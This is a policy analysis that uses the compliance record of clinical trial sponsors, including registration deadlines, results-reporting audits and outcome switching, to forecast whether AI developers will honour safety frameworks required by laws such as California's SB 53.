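# What Clinical Trial Registry Compliance Predicts About AI Safety Commitments

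## What trial sponsors and AI developers have promised

A clinical trial registry is a public database of medical experiments on people. A trial's sponsor, the organization responsible for it, records which treatment it is testing, on whom, how many participants it plans to recruit, and which measurement it will use to judge whether the treatment works. On some registries, the sponsor later posts the results too. The best-known registry is ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine runs.

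The companies that build the most capable AI models have begun to publish comparable commitments, called safety frameworks. Each framework states which dangerous capabilities the developer tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. Three US states have since passed laws that require the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it.

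A trial registry entry and an AI safety framework are both public statements by an organization about its own future conduct, and in both cases the organization holds most of the evidence on whether it kept its word. Researchers have studied trial sponsors for two decades, and the trial record may help forecast whether AI developers will honor their frameworks, meaning that they do what the text in force at the time required, by the deadline it set. It may also help forecast whether anyone will verify this. Verification requires someone outside the company, with enough access to find a breach, to check and publish the finding. How useful the trial record is for these forecasts depends on how similar the two kinds of promises are.

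### Why registries exist

In 1980 doctors gave lorcainide, a drug that suppresses irregular heartbeats, to 48 patients with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 47 others. By the sixth week nine of the lorcainide patients had died, compared with one of the placebo patients. The drug did appear to reduce severe arrhythmias, which was the effect the trial was designed to test. *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, a methodological paper that reworks the trial's figures, reports severe arrhythmias at week six in 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients with usable recordings and in 13 of the 34 placebo patients. The investigators attributed the deaths to chance. The drug's development stopped for commercial reasons, and the results weren't published until 1993.

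Meanwhile, doctors widely prescribed other drugs of the same class, and later trials confirmed that these raised mortality, according to the review *Reporting bias in medical research*. When the lorcainide investigators finally published, they wrote that earlier publication "might have provided an early warning of trouble ahead". The case proves somewhat less than people who cite it tend to assume. Iain Chalmers, a British researcher who helped found the Cochrane network for reviewing medical evidence, noted in a letter that systematic reviews of the late 1980s had already shown these drugs to be probably lethal, without the lorcainide data. Doctors kept using the drugs anyway, so making evidence available through a registry does not ensure that anyone acts on it. Chalmers (2015) thought that attention to those reviews would have prevented many of the deaths.

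Registering a trial at its start leaves a record of it even if the sponsor never publishes, so reviewers know results are missing. It also fixes the main outcome in advance, which exposes outcome switching, the practice of reporting a different main outcome from the one registered. Both benefits weaken if the sponsor registers after seeing data. For that reason, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion to the standard guideline for reporting randomized trials, treats prospective registration, meaning registration before any participant joins, as the minimum.

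### How the duty grew, 1997 to 2017

Congress took the first step with the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997. It told the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up a public registry of trials testing experimental drugs against serious or life-threatening diseases. The Act was meant at least partly to help patients find trials open to them. In *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Reporting*, Sheehan (2008) told advisers to the National Library of Medicine that sponsors had 21 days after approval of a trial's protocol, its written design, to submit the details. The Act set no fine for failing to register.

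ClinicalTrials.gov opened on February 29, 2000. Two months later it held over 4,000 studies, most of them NIH's own, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Debut of ClinicalTrials.gov* (2000). Drug companies were slower to register their trials.

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its 11 member journals would consider a trial for publication only if the sponsor had registered it at or before the start of enrollment. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after July 1, 2005, and older trials had until September 13 of that year to register. De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005) restated the condition that May in *Update on Trials Registration*. The editors had no legal power, but researchers badly wanted to publish in their journals. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted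 to The BMJ*, a 2026 study, credits the rule with a major effect on behavior for this reason, and warns that journals weaken the threat of rejection when they publish late-registered trials anyway.

In 2005 Maine went further than the federal government by requiring drug companies to post trial results as well as register their trials. Its legislature repealed the law in 2011, and the repealing act's title gave the purpose as making the state's drug disclosure laws consistent with federal law. By then federal law had gone further than Maine's. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) widened the range of trials that sponsors had to register and required them to submit summary results, which are structured tables of a trial's findings, posted on the registry separately from any journal article. *History, Policies, and Laws*, the registry's timeline, lists the penalties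 Congress attached, which were loss of NIH grant money and fines of up to $10,000 a day.

Congress left the details to a regulation. The registry began accepting results in September 2008, but several years later officials were still debating whether sponsors should have to post results for products that the FDA had never approved. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees both the FDA and NIH, issued the Final Rule in September 2016. It took effect on January 18, 2017, more than nine years after the statute, and required sponsors to post those results for trials finishing from that date on. NIH adopted a matching policy for every trial it funds, whatever the product.

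### What the law requires today

The duties cover applicable clinical trials and fall on the responsible party, meaning the sponsor or an investigator the sponsor designates. Under HHS's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2020), the codified text of the Final Rule, a drug trial is applicable if it assigns participants to treatments, is not a phase 1 trial (the first, small tests in people), studies a product the FDA regulates, and has a link to the United States. That link can be a US site, a US-made export, or an FDA investigational drug number. Small feasibility studies of medical devices are not covered.

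Most registered studies therefore fall outside the law's reporting requirements. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) puts the registry at more than 500,000 studies and cites a preliminary FDA analysis in which fewer than 15% of those begun between January 2017 and January 2023 seemed to fall under the requirements. Older trials were even less likely to qualify. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (Malički, Nachev and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,091 trials that finished collecting their main data between 2014 and 2017 and found that the law required results from 92. Outsiders cannot always tell which trials are covered, because the FDA uses confidential filings to decide.

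Federal law requires a responsible party to register an applicable clinical trial no later than 21 calendar days after the first participant enrolls. A participant enrolls by agreeing to take part after the informed-consent process, so people whom the team screens and turns away do not count. This deadline is looser than the journal editors' rule, so a trial registered two weeks after the first participant enrolls complies with federal law but is ineligible for publication in a journal that follows the ICMJE.

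Summary results are due no later than one year after the primary completion date, the day the last data for the trial's main outcome are collected. If data for secondary outcomes come in later, those results have their own one-year clock. A sponsor can lawfully delay in several ways:

- It can certify, before the deadline, that the FDA had not approved the product for any use when the trial reached its primary completion date and that it means to go on developing the product. Results then fall due 30 days after the FDA approves the product, or 30 days after the sponsor has withdrawn its application and left it withdrawn for 210 days.
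- A manufacturer that wants approval for a new use of a product already on the market can make a similar certification, provided that it has applied or will apply within a year. Here an FDA letter that ends the review without approval also starts the 30 days.
- Any responsible party can ask NIH for an extension for good cause, more than once if need be. It must ask before the deadline, give its reasons and estimate when the results will arrive.
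- NIH can also waive the results requirement.

Both kinds of certification expire two years after the sponsor certifies. Califf and colleagues mistakenly count the two years from the primary completion date. A sponsor that certifies just before the one-year deadline can legally post its results almost three years after the primary completion date, or later with a good-cause extension. Measuring lateness against the one-year deadline alone therefore overcounts violations.

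Responsible parties must also review the record at least every 12 months and report within 30 days when recruitment status changes or the trial reaches its primary completion date. The rule forbids false or misleading entries. It also requires NIH to keep every earlier version of a record public, so if a sponsor changes its main outcome partway through a trial, anyone can compare the new wording with the old.

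HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026) sets the current maximum penalty at $15,107 for all violations in a single proceeding. If a violation continues more than 30 days after the FDA gives notice, the agency can add up to $15,107 for each further day until the responsible party corrects it. A full year at that rate would cost about $5.5 million. The law firm Baker McKenzie reports that the White House budget office allowed no further inflation adjustment for 2026 because a government shutdown had interrupted the price data. HHS can also withhold remaining or future grant money from a grantee that fails to submit required trial information, after giving it 30 days to comply.

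### Planned enrollment and ordered enrollment

Every registry record lists a target enrollment, the number of participants the sponsor says it plans to recruit. The Final Rule defines this number as an estimate and requires the sponsor to replace it with the actual number once the trial reaches its primary completion date. The rule does not require sponsors to reach the target, though readers can easily mistake it for a promise. If a trial planned for 400 people and stopped at 90, its sponsor complies by reporting the 90 and, if the trial ended early, saying why it stopped.

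The FDA also imposes some enrollment duties itself. Under the 2007 Act, it can order a company to run a trial of an approved drug to settle a safety question, with a timetable and regular reports on how many participants have joined. Since the end of 2022, it has also had to set conditions for follow-up trials of drugs given accelerated approval, which lets them reach the market on early evidence. Those conditions can include enrollment targets. A company that violates the requirements for ordered postmarketing trials faces up to $377,701 per violation, 25 times the registry fine, and up to $1,510,803 in a single proceeding. When a sponsor enrolls too few participants, it therefore matters a good deal whether it missed its own plan or a target the FDA set, but most registry records contain only the plan.

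### What a safety framework contains

Safety frameworks have no fixed format, but the published ones resemble each other. The developer names a few areas in which a model could contribute to mass harm, usually biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that do AI research or escape control. For each area, it describes a capability threshold, the tests it will run to see whether a model is near that threshold, and the safeguards it will add if the model reaches it. The developer also states who in the company makes these decisions and how the framework can change. With each model, it publishes a report called a system card, which describes the model's tests, their results, and its safeguards.

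The core of a framework is a conditional promise, often called an if-then commitment. For example, under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in October 2024, the company had to apply its ASL-3 safeguards if a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These safeguards consist of tighter security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and stronger barriers against misuse by customers. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic had to find interim measures that gave the same assurance, and if it could not, it had to restrict the model.

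Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but said it could no longer rule this out and acted as a precaution. That was the careful course, but the promise differs from a trial sponsor's in what triggers it. A sponsor's duty to register begins on the day a person signs a consent form, and its duty to report begins on another date that anyone can look up. Anthropic's duty to apply the safeguards began when it judged its own test results worrying enough. A developer could break such a promise by testing badly or interpreting the results generously, and nobody could detect this by checking dates on a public record.

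### From pledges to statutes

AI developers made their first collective promises in July 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) announced voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have their own staff and outsiders try to elicit dangerous behavior from new models before release, to share information about risks with each other and with governments, to protect unreleased model weights, to give users a way to recognize AI-generated content, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. The commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. They had no deadlines or penalties, and the companies meant them to last until regulation covered much the same issues.

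At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Each company would set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. This promise is much closer to a registry duty than the White House text because it specified a document and a deadline, but each company would still judge the quality of its own framework.

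California then made the voluntary document a legal requirement. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the policy group Center Forward (2026). The Act applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on the handful of large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

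A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website, and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer sets and tests capability thresholds, uses outside assessors, secures unreleased weights, and handles the risks of using a model inside the company. It covers catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

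Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and of any role outsiders played in them. Summaries of the risks from internal use go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are not made public. Developers must report serious incidents to the same office within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, they must alert a suitable public authority within 24 hours. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages from what they publish.

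The Act allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. A company can be penalized for failing to publish or submit a required document, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow the framework. Before 2026, following the framework was a promise that California law did not enforce.

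The developer still writes the framework it must follow, though. According to a Brookings Institution analysis, much of SB 53 codifies practices the major companies already claimed to follow. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that the state deliberately lets companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, with government bodies checking their claims, because the companies hold most of the technical expertise. This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, since a precise one is easier to breach and a breach can bring fines. Trial sponsors have some of the same incentive because they choose their own outcomes and enrollment targets, but they cannot choose the 21-day deadline for registration or the one-year deadline for reporting results.

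Two other states have copied the model. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, and lawmakers amended it in March 2026 to match California's closely, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. It is the only one of the three laws to require third-party audits, which begin in 2028, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by the startup advocacy group Engine. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute compares all three laws and argues that required transparency is the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

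The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Signatories to the code's safety chapter must write a framework and submit it to the European Commission's AI Office. Under the Act, providers of general-purpose AI models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

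The state laws may not last in their present form. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) warns that a federal executive order could lead to challenges against some of them. In an earlier case, a stronger federal law made Maine's drug trial law redundant, but a weaker federal law that displaced SB 53 would reduce what AI developers are required to do.

### Which duties match

The table pairs each trial duty with the nearest duty on AI developers, which comes from SB 53 unless otherwise noted. Applying trial figures to AI companies calls for the most caution where the duties match poorly.

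| Trial duty | Nearest AI counterpart | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Register each trial within 21 days of first enrollment | Publish a safety framework | Poor. A registry entry describes one trial in standard fields. A framework covers a whole company in its own words, and no public list shows which models are in training. |
| Post summary results within one year of the primary completion date | Publish a transparency report or system card with each new model | Good for released models. Models used only inside the company trigger no public report. |
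| Delay results by certification or good-cause extension | Black out trade secrets and security-sensitive passages | Partial. A certified delay runs out after two years, and a redaction can be permanent. |
| Keep the registered main outcome, with all earlier versions on public view | Follow the framework, and publish material changes with reasons within 30 days | Partial. Both expose changes, but NIH keeps the old versions of a trial record, and the AI developer publishes its own. |
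| State a target enrollment, then report the actual number | State future tests and safeguards in the framework | Poor. Missing a target enrollment is lawful and shows up as a number. Missing a commitment in a framework can be a violation, and often no number reveals it. |
| Run and enroll a trial that the FDA has ordered | Undergo third-party audits (Illinois, from 2028) | Poor. The FDA decides what the company must study. An auditor examines what the company chose to do. |
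| Submit nothing false or misleading | Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk or compliance | Good. |
| Pay up to $15,107 a day once 30 days have passed after notice | Pay up to $1 million per violation | Partial. The trial fine grows until the sponsor complies. The AI penalty is larger at the outset and has no daily charge. |

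## How often sponsors reported trial results

Researchers have measured compliance with the duty to post summary results more often than with any other trial duty in the table above. Anyone can download the registry, find the date a trial's results were due, and check whether they were posted. Deciding which trials had to post results is harder, and successive auditors have used different criteria.

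### Audits from 2012 to 2026

*Compliance with mandatory reporting of clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Prayle, Hurley and Smyth, 2012) was the first systematic audit. In January 2011, the three University of Nottingham researchers searched the registry for trials of phase 2 or later that had finished during 2009, had a US site and tested a drug, device or biological agent. They found 1,465. The one-year deadline then applied only to products the FDA had already approved, so they checked each drug against the agency's list of approved products, which left 738 trials. Sponsors had posted results for 163 of these (22%), compared with 10% of the 727 trials without a deadline, so the legal duty seems to have made some difference.

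Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman, asked the FDA to explain, and the agency disputed the figure. *FDA disagrees with BMJ study that found clinical trials were not being reported* (Hawkes, 2012) reports an FDA assistant commissioner's reply that the sample included some trials that ended before the law took effect and others, such as uncontrolled trials, that were exempt. Prayle and colleagues had anticipated part of this. When they counted only the 347 trials whose records gave every drug's brand name, which left little doubt that the FDA had approved the drugs, the rate rose only to 28%. That check did not remove uncontrolled trials, so that objection stands.

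*Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues, 2015) was the next audit, and it was much larger. Registry records then had no field showing whether the law covered a trial, so the audit used an algorithm, built with advice from the National Library of Medicine, to identify trials that were "highly likely" to be covered. It selected 13,327 that ended between January 2008 and August 2012. Sponsors reported results within a year of the trial's end for 13.4% of them, and had reported results for 38.3% by September 2013. Sponsors of the most recent trials had barely a year to report by then, so the 38.3% understates how many trials eventually had results reported.

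European rules required sponsors to report results within a year of completion for every trial of a medicinal product conducted there since 2004. The Oxford researcher Ben Goldacre and his colleagues estimated in 2018 that sponsors had reported results as required for 49.5% of trials on the EU register, a figure quoted in *Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities*.

In the United States, the Final Rule made it much easier to tell which trials were covered by tying the definition of an applicable trial to particular fields in the registry record. The first results under the rule were due in January 2018. For *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) wrote a program that applied the official criteria to all 316,342 trials on the registry in September 2019. They excluded 294,817 that were not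 covered, 16,650 that were not yet due, and 666 whose sponsors had obtained a certified delay. That left 4,209 trials with results due, with a median of 57 participants. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 (40.9%) and at any time for 2,686 (63.8%).

NIH leaders had predicted "rapid increases" in reporting once the rule took effect, according to the University of Oxford's announcement of the study. But DeVito and colleagues found that the on-time rate had been flat since July 2018.

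The Oxford team also runs a public website, the FDAAA TrialsTracker, which repeats the count daily and ranks sponsors. Malički and colleagues used it for the newest independent figure, reporting that by April 2025 sponsors had submitted results for 20,039 of 25,691 due trials, or 78%. They describe this in their introduction as the share reported within a year, but in their discussion as the share reported at any time. The second description is almost certainly correct, since the on-time share was still close to 40% in 2022.

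In April 2026, just after sending reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, the FDA (2026) announced that 29.6% of the studies highly likely to fall under the reporting requirement had no results on the registry. Its press release doesn't give the number of studies or explain how the FDA calculated the percentage.

| US count | Trials treated as due | Results on time | Results at any time |
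|---|---|---|---|
| Prayle and colleagues | 738 trials of approved drugs that ended in 2009 | Not counted separately | 22%, one to two years after the trials ended |
| Anderson and colleagues | 13,327 trials that ended from 2008 to 2012 | 13.4% | 38.3% by September 2013 |
| DeVito and colleagues | 4,209 trials due under the Final Rule | 40.9% | 63.8% by September 2019 |
| TrialsTracker, from Malički and colleagues | 25,691 trials due under the Final Rule | Not given | 78% by April 2025 |
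| FDA | Studies "highly likely" to be covered, number not given | Not given | 70.4% in 2026 |

### Why the rates differ

Counting exempt trials as due makes reporting rates look too low, and in the early audits this error mostly affected companies' rates. Anderson and colleagues reviewed a sample of the trials in their study and concluded that 45% of the industry-funded ones had owed no results, against 6% of those funded by the NIH and 9% of those funded by other government or academic institutions. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Few trial sponsors meet data reporting deadlines* gives the on-time rates for the same groups as 17%, 8.1% and 5.7%. If none of the exempt trials reported on time, the rate among trials that did owe results was about 31% for industry and 8.6% for the NIH. The 31% is an upper limit because some sponsors post results they do not owe.

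The difference between 13.4% on time in the 2015 audit and 40.9% in the 2020 audit does not measure improvement, because the audits selected trials differently. DeVito and colleagues, who ran the 2020 audit, think both earlier US audits included trials the law did not cover. Their own method errs toward leaving out trials the law did cover, because it excluded any trial whose status only confidential information could settle.

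A single compliance rate can also hide the difference between late results and missing ones. Of the 2,487 trials that had missed the deadline by September 2019, 964 had reported late and 1,523 had not reported at all. The median delay between primary completion and submission was 424 days, 59 more than the law allows. *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* (Kendall, Rechberger and colleagues, 2025) found that 13% of 255 trials in an aggressive brain cancer reported on time and 82.7% reported within five years. But the study excluded trials with no results, so the 82.7% describes only sponsors who reported eventually. About a third of the trials posted results in the second year.

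The share of trials with results also grows as trials get older, because sponsors can report late. In September 2019, no trial under the Final Rule was more than about 20 months past its deadline. By April 2025, some were more than seven years past theirs. Part of the rise from 64% to 78% would therefore have happened even if sponsors' habits had stayed the same.

Results still in quality review also complicate the count, because National Library of Medicine staff check each submission before it appears on the public site. DeVito and colleagues counted these results as reported on the date they were submitted. Prayle and colleagues relied on the public site, so they presumably counted such results as missing. The FDA sent its 2026 reminders both to sponsors who seemed to have submitted nothing and to some whose submissions may not have cleared review.

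Differences of this kind may explain why the FDA found no results for 29.6% of studies when TrialsTracker data had implied 22% a year earlier. The FDA can also use its confidential filings to check which trials the reporting requirement covers. Nobody can tell which figure is more accurate until the agency publishes its method, but between a fifth and a third of the trials required to report results seem to have none.

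### Which sponsors report

Companies have usually reported more often than universities. In Prayle and colleagues' 2009 cohort, 40% of the trials funded solely by industry had results reported (126 of 317), compared with 9% of the rest (37 of 421). DeVito and colleagues adjusted for trial phase, location, sponsor size and other features, and found that a company's odds of reporting on time were about three times those of a sponsor outside both industry and the US government. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4%.

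Experience made a larger difference than the type of sponsor. DeVito and colleagues divided sponsors into four groups by how many trials they had registered. The most active group submitted 66% of its results on time and the least active 21%, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *Less than half of US clinical trials comply with reporting regulations*. After adjustment, the most active sponsors had roughly 12 times the odds of reporting on time and 17 times the odds of reporting at all.

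The AI developers with the heaviest duties under California's SB 53 are large commercial companies. They look more like the busiest industry sponsors than like the average one, so the 66% is a better starting point for them than the 41%. However, they have had less practice. A big drug company may have dozens of trial results due and can build a routine around reporting them, whereas an AI developer releases only a few major models a year.

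Several findings complicate the picture of diligent companies and negligent universities:

- Company trials were more likely than others to stay unreported once they were overdue, DeVito and colleagues found. Companies either report near the deadline or tend not to report.
- Among the brain cancer trials, funding made no detectable difference to speed. The median time to report was 25 months for industry, 28.5 for NIH and 26 for other funders. Because Kendall and colleagues had dropped the trials without results, they could not test whether one group was likelier to report nothing.
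- Bruckner, who writes for the transparency campaign TranspariMED, describes a study in which publicly funded trials had results on the registry more often, while industry trials had more in journals. That study mixed trials that owed results with trials that did not.
- At seven California universities, Malički and colleagues found registry results for 46% of the trials they examined. Yet among the 92 that legally owed results, only two were both overdue and a California university's responsibility.

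The California figures suggest that much of the apparent noncompliance by academic sponsors involves trials whose results the statute doesn't require them to report. But the figures come from large research universities, and smaller institutions may comply less often.

### Trials behind drug approvals

Trials that companies used to win FDA approval have the best reporting record. Zou, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*, collected the agency's review documents for the 37 new neurological and psychiatric drugs it approved from 2005 to 2014. The documents described 142 industry-funded trials of whether the drugs worked. The 2007 law applied to 41 of these trials, and the other 101 were too early to be covered. The researchers then searched for each trial on the registry and in medical journals, finishing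 in March 2017, at least two years after the last approval.

Companies had registered 65 of the 101 earlier trials and posted results for 10. They had registered and posted results for all 41 later trials. Results for the later trials were due within 30 days of approval, and companies met that deadline for 32 of the 41 (78%).

The review documents also included FDA reviewers' independent rating of each trial as positive, negative or equivocal, which a registry audit lacks. Before the law, companies published all 72 positive trials with conclusions that matched the agency's. Of the 29 negative or equivocal trials, 10 never reached a journal and 7 appeared with a misleading interpretation. For instance, a paper on the fibromyalgia drug milnacipran reported significant improvements in pain, while the FDA's reviewers found no significant effect on pain considered alone. After the law, companies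 published all 35 positive trials and all 6 negative or equivocal ones, one with a misleading interpretation.

The change from 10% to 100% somewhat exaggerates the law's effect. When the earlier trials ended, the registry had no place to post results, and no federal law later required their sponsors to post them. Zou and colleagues had no comparison group and acknowledge that other pressures, including academic campaigning for transparency, may have contributed. The sample is also small. Even if companies failed to post results for 7% of such trials in the long run, a sample of 41 would include no failures about one time in twenty.

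The study included only approved drugs, so it doesn't show how often sponsors reported trial results for drugs they abandoned. The rules at the time often didn't require sponsors to report those results.

Despite those limits, the study suggests that sponsors report well when they need something from the regulator. A company applying for approval has already given the FDA its trial results, so leaving them off the registry would hide them only from the public. It also has regulatory staff and will probably need FDA approval for another product soon. Zou and colleagues did not test these explanations separately. By contrast, none of the three state laws requires AI developers to obtain approval before releasing a model.

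A newer, broader study gives some reason for caution about the perfect score. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued 6,763 studies linked to the new drugs the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that sponsors took more than a year on average to post results. Certified delays may account for part of that, but even sponsors who win approval often seem to post results well after the trial ends.

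### Suppression or inertia

Auditors can count missing results, but the registry does not show why they are missing. When the FDA published its 2026 figure of 29.6%, its commissioner, Marty Makary, said, "Far too often, companies are suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results." He added that sponsors had an ethical duty to publish regardless of the effect on their share price. The FDA release contained no analysis to support the claim of suppression, and its figure does not separate companies from universities, or unfavorable results from favorable ones.

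Lawyers who advise on FDA rules disagree. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, accept that a few sponsors may withhold bad results on purpose, but say the usual causes in their experience are missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible for reporting. Sometimes the original sponsor no longer exists. Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) lists similar weaknesses, including poor tracking of deadlines across studies, slow data cleaning and weak coordination with the contractors who run trials. Both firms write for the companies whose conduct is in question, so they have some reason to prefer the innocent explanation.

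FDA officials had also favored centralized reporting. George Tidmarsh, then director of the agency's drug center, wrote that large companies generally report better than academic medical centers and pointed to their established regulatory affairs departments (Tidmarsh, in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*). He also cited a project by the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, which worked with the FDA and recommended that institutions manage reporting centrally. For that project, *Improving ClinicalTrials.gov Registration and Reporting* (2024), researchers interviewed and surveyed the people who submit trial information. They know the practical obstacles well, but they may not know if an employer hid a result, and are unlikely to volunteer it if they do.

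Fagan's *The Governance of Clinical Trial Data* (2026) argues that each side is describing a different kind of trial. In late-stage trials of potentially very profitable drugs, a company may gain a great deal by hiding a failure, so he thinks only real penalties will work. In small academic trials, nobody gains much from secrecy, but the grant has run out, the staff have left, and the principal investigator gets no professional credit for uploading the results. Fagan estimates that the work takes about 40 hours, or $2,400 to $3,200 at freelance writing rates, plus about $2,200 in administrative fees.

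His account is plausible, but he argues from incentives and presents no direct evidence of motive. Some of the pilot and early-phase studies he means also fall outside the reporting law, so their sponsors can lawfully leave the results unreported. The cost explanation would be hard to extend to AI companies, because a shortage of a few thousand dollars cannot explain a missing report from a developer with more than $500 million in revenue.

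If inertia is the main cause at universities, reporting should be poor where staffing is thin and improve as staffing grows. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* (Keyes, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on staffing. Of the 249 US academic organizations that had answered a survey in 2016 and 2017, 162 replied to a follow-up in 2023. The median organization devoted 0.08 of a full-time post, about three hours a week, to registration and reporting in the first survey and half a post by 2023. The share with a policy on reporting results rose from 35% to 68%.

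Only 34% of the organizations had a policy for investigators who leave, which is one of the breakdowns the lawyers describe. Only 55% of the organizations that answered a question on penalties could penalize an investigator for failing to register or report. Organizations with fewer than 100 registry records had a median of 0.05 of a post, while those with more than 1,000 had one full post. This fits the inertia account well, because the busiest sponsors also report best.

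The survey cannot prove that hiring staff raised reporting rates, because Keyes and colleagues did not match each organization's staffing to its reporting rate. Organizations that had neglected reporting may also have been less likely to answer the survey the second time. And universities may have hired staff because of outside pressure that was already making investigators report.

The suppression account predicts that unfavorable results go missing more often than favorable ones. Before the 2007 law they did, at least in journals. Zou and colleagues counted 10 unpublished trials among 29. They also cite earlier studies of drugs for depression, anxiety and psychosis, which found that companies left 80 to 90% of negative or equivocal trials unpublished or published them misleadingly, while nearly all positive trials were published. For several drugs, including the antidepressant paroxetine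 and the epilepsy drug gabapentin, damaging data surfaced only when lawsuits exposed company documents. Makary's charge therefore has a solid historical basis.

The evidence since the law is mixed. The approvals study found no unpublished unfavorable trials after 2007, but it included only six unfavorable trials from that period. Fagan cites a 2022 review, which concluded that bias toward positive results remains high even though reporting has increased. That review covers journal publication, which editors influence as well as sponsors, so it does not show that sponsors selectively withhold results from the registry.

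Inertia explains most missing results better than suppression does. The gaps are largest among sponsors with few trials, and universities, which rarely have a share price to protect, have generally reported less than companies. Suppression could still explain some of the company trials that stay unreported long after the deadline, but a small firm that went bankrupt would leave the same record. Researchers would need to know what the unposted results show to tell suppression from other causes. Zou and colleagues could do this because the FDA publishes its reviews of approved drugs, but outsiders usually have no such document for a drug that a company abandoned.

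## How often sponsors kept to what they registered: timing, outcomes and enrollment

Registry results are more useful if readers can compare them with a plan the sponsor wrote before seeing any data. Researchers have checked how well sponsors kept to these plans, usually by comparing old registry entries with the papers that followed. The FDA also keeps a list of studies that companies must run, or have agreed to run, once a drug is on the market, and several teams have counted how many the companies finished.

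### Registering before the first participant joins

A sponsor that registers a trial late may already know how its patients are doing. It can choose as its main outcome whichever measurement looks best so far, and only the registration date will distinguish the entry from a plan made in advance.

Late registration is common. *Prospective registration and reporting of trial number in randomised clinical trials* (Al-Durra, Nolan and colleagues, 2020) found that researchers had registered 3,013 of 7,218 trials published in 2018 (42%) before enrolling anyone. The study covered only registered trials, so the rate among all published trials must be lower. Authors who explained a delay cited lack of awareness, an oversight, or a registration process that took longer than they expected. *Clinical trial registration was associated with lower risk of bias* traced 1,177 trials from 100 Cochrane reviews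 and found registry entries for 368. Only 135 entries, or 11% of the whole sample, predated enrollment.

That sample goes back to 2005, and sponsors have improved since. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* cites a review in which the share of trials registered prospectively rose from 3% in 2009 to 21% in 2013, and later studies that found 59% in rheumatology and 69% for trials from Switzerland. At the seven California universities, Malički and colleagues found that investigators had registered 64% of trials prospectively. The share rose from 52% of trials that finished in 2014 to 71% in 2017, and ranged from 29% at UC Irvine to 74% at UC San Francisco. The California figures somewhat overstate compliance because most records lacked an exact start day, so the researchers accepted any trial registered by the end of the month in which it started.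 They also drew their sample from the registry, which excluded trials that nobody had registered.

*Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* reports that 47 (10%) of 486 trials in high-impact specialty journals, most of them published since 2013, had no registration. In the approvals study by Zou and colleagues, drug companies registered every trial that the 2007 law covered, but the researchers did not check whether the companies did so before enrollment.

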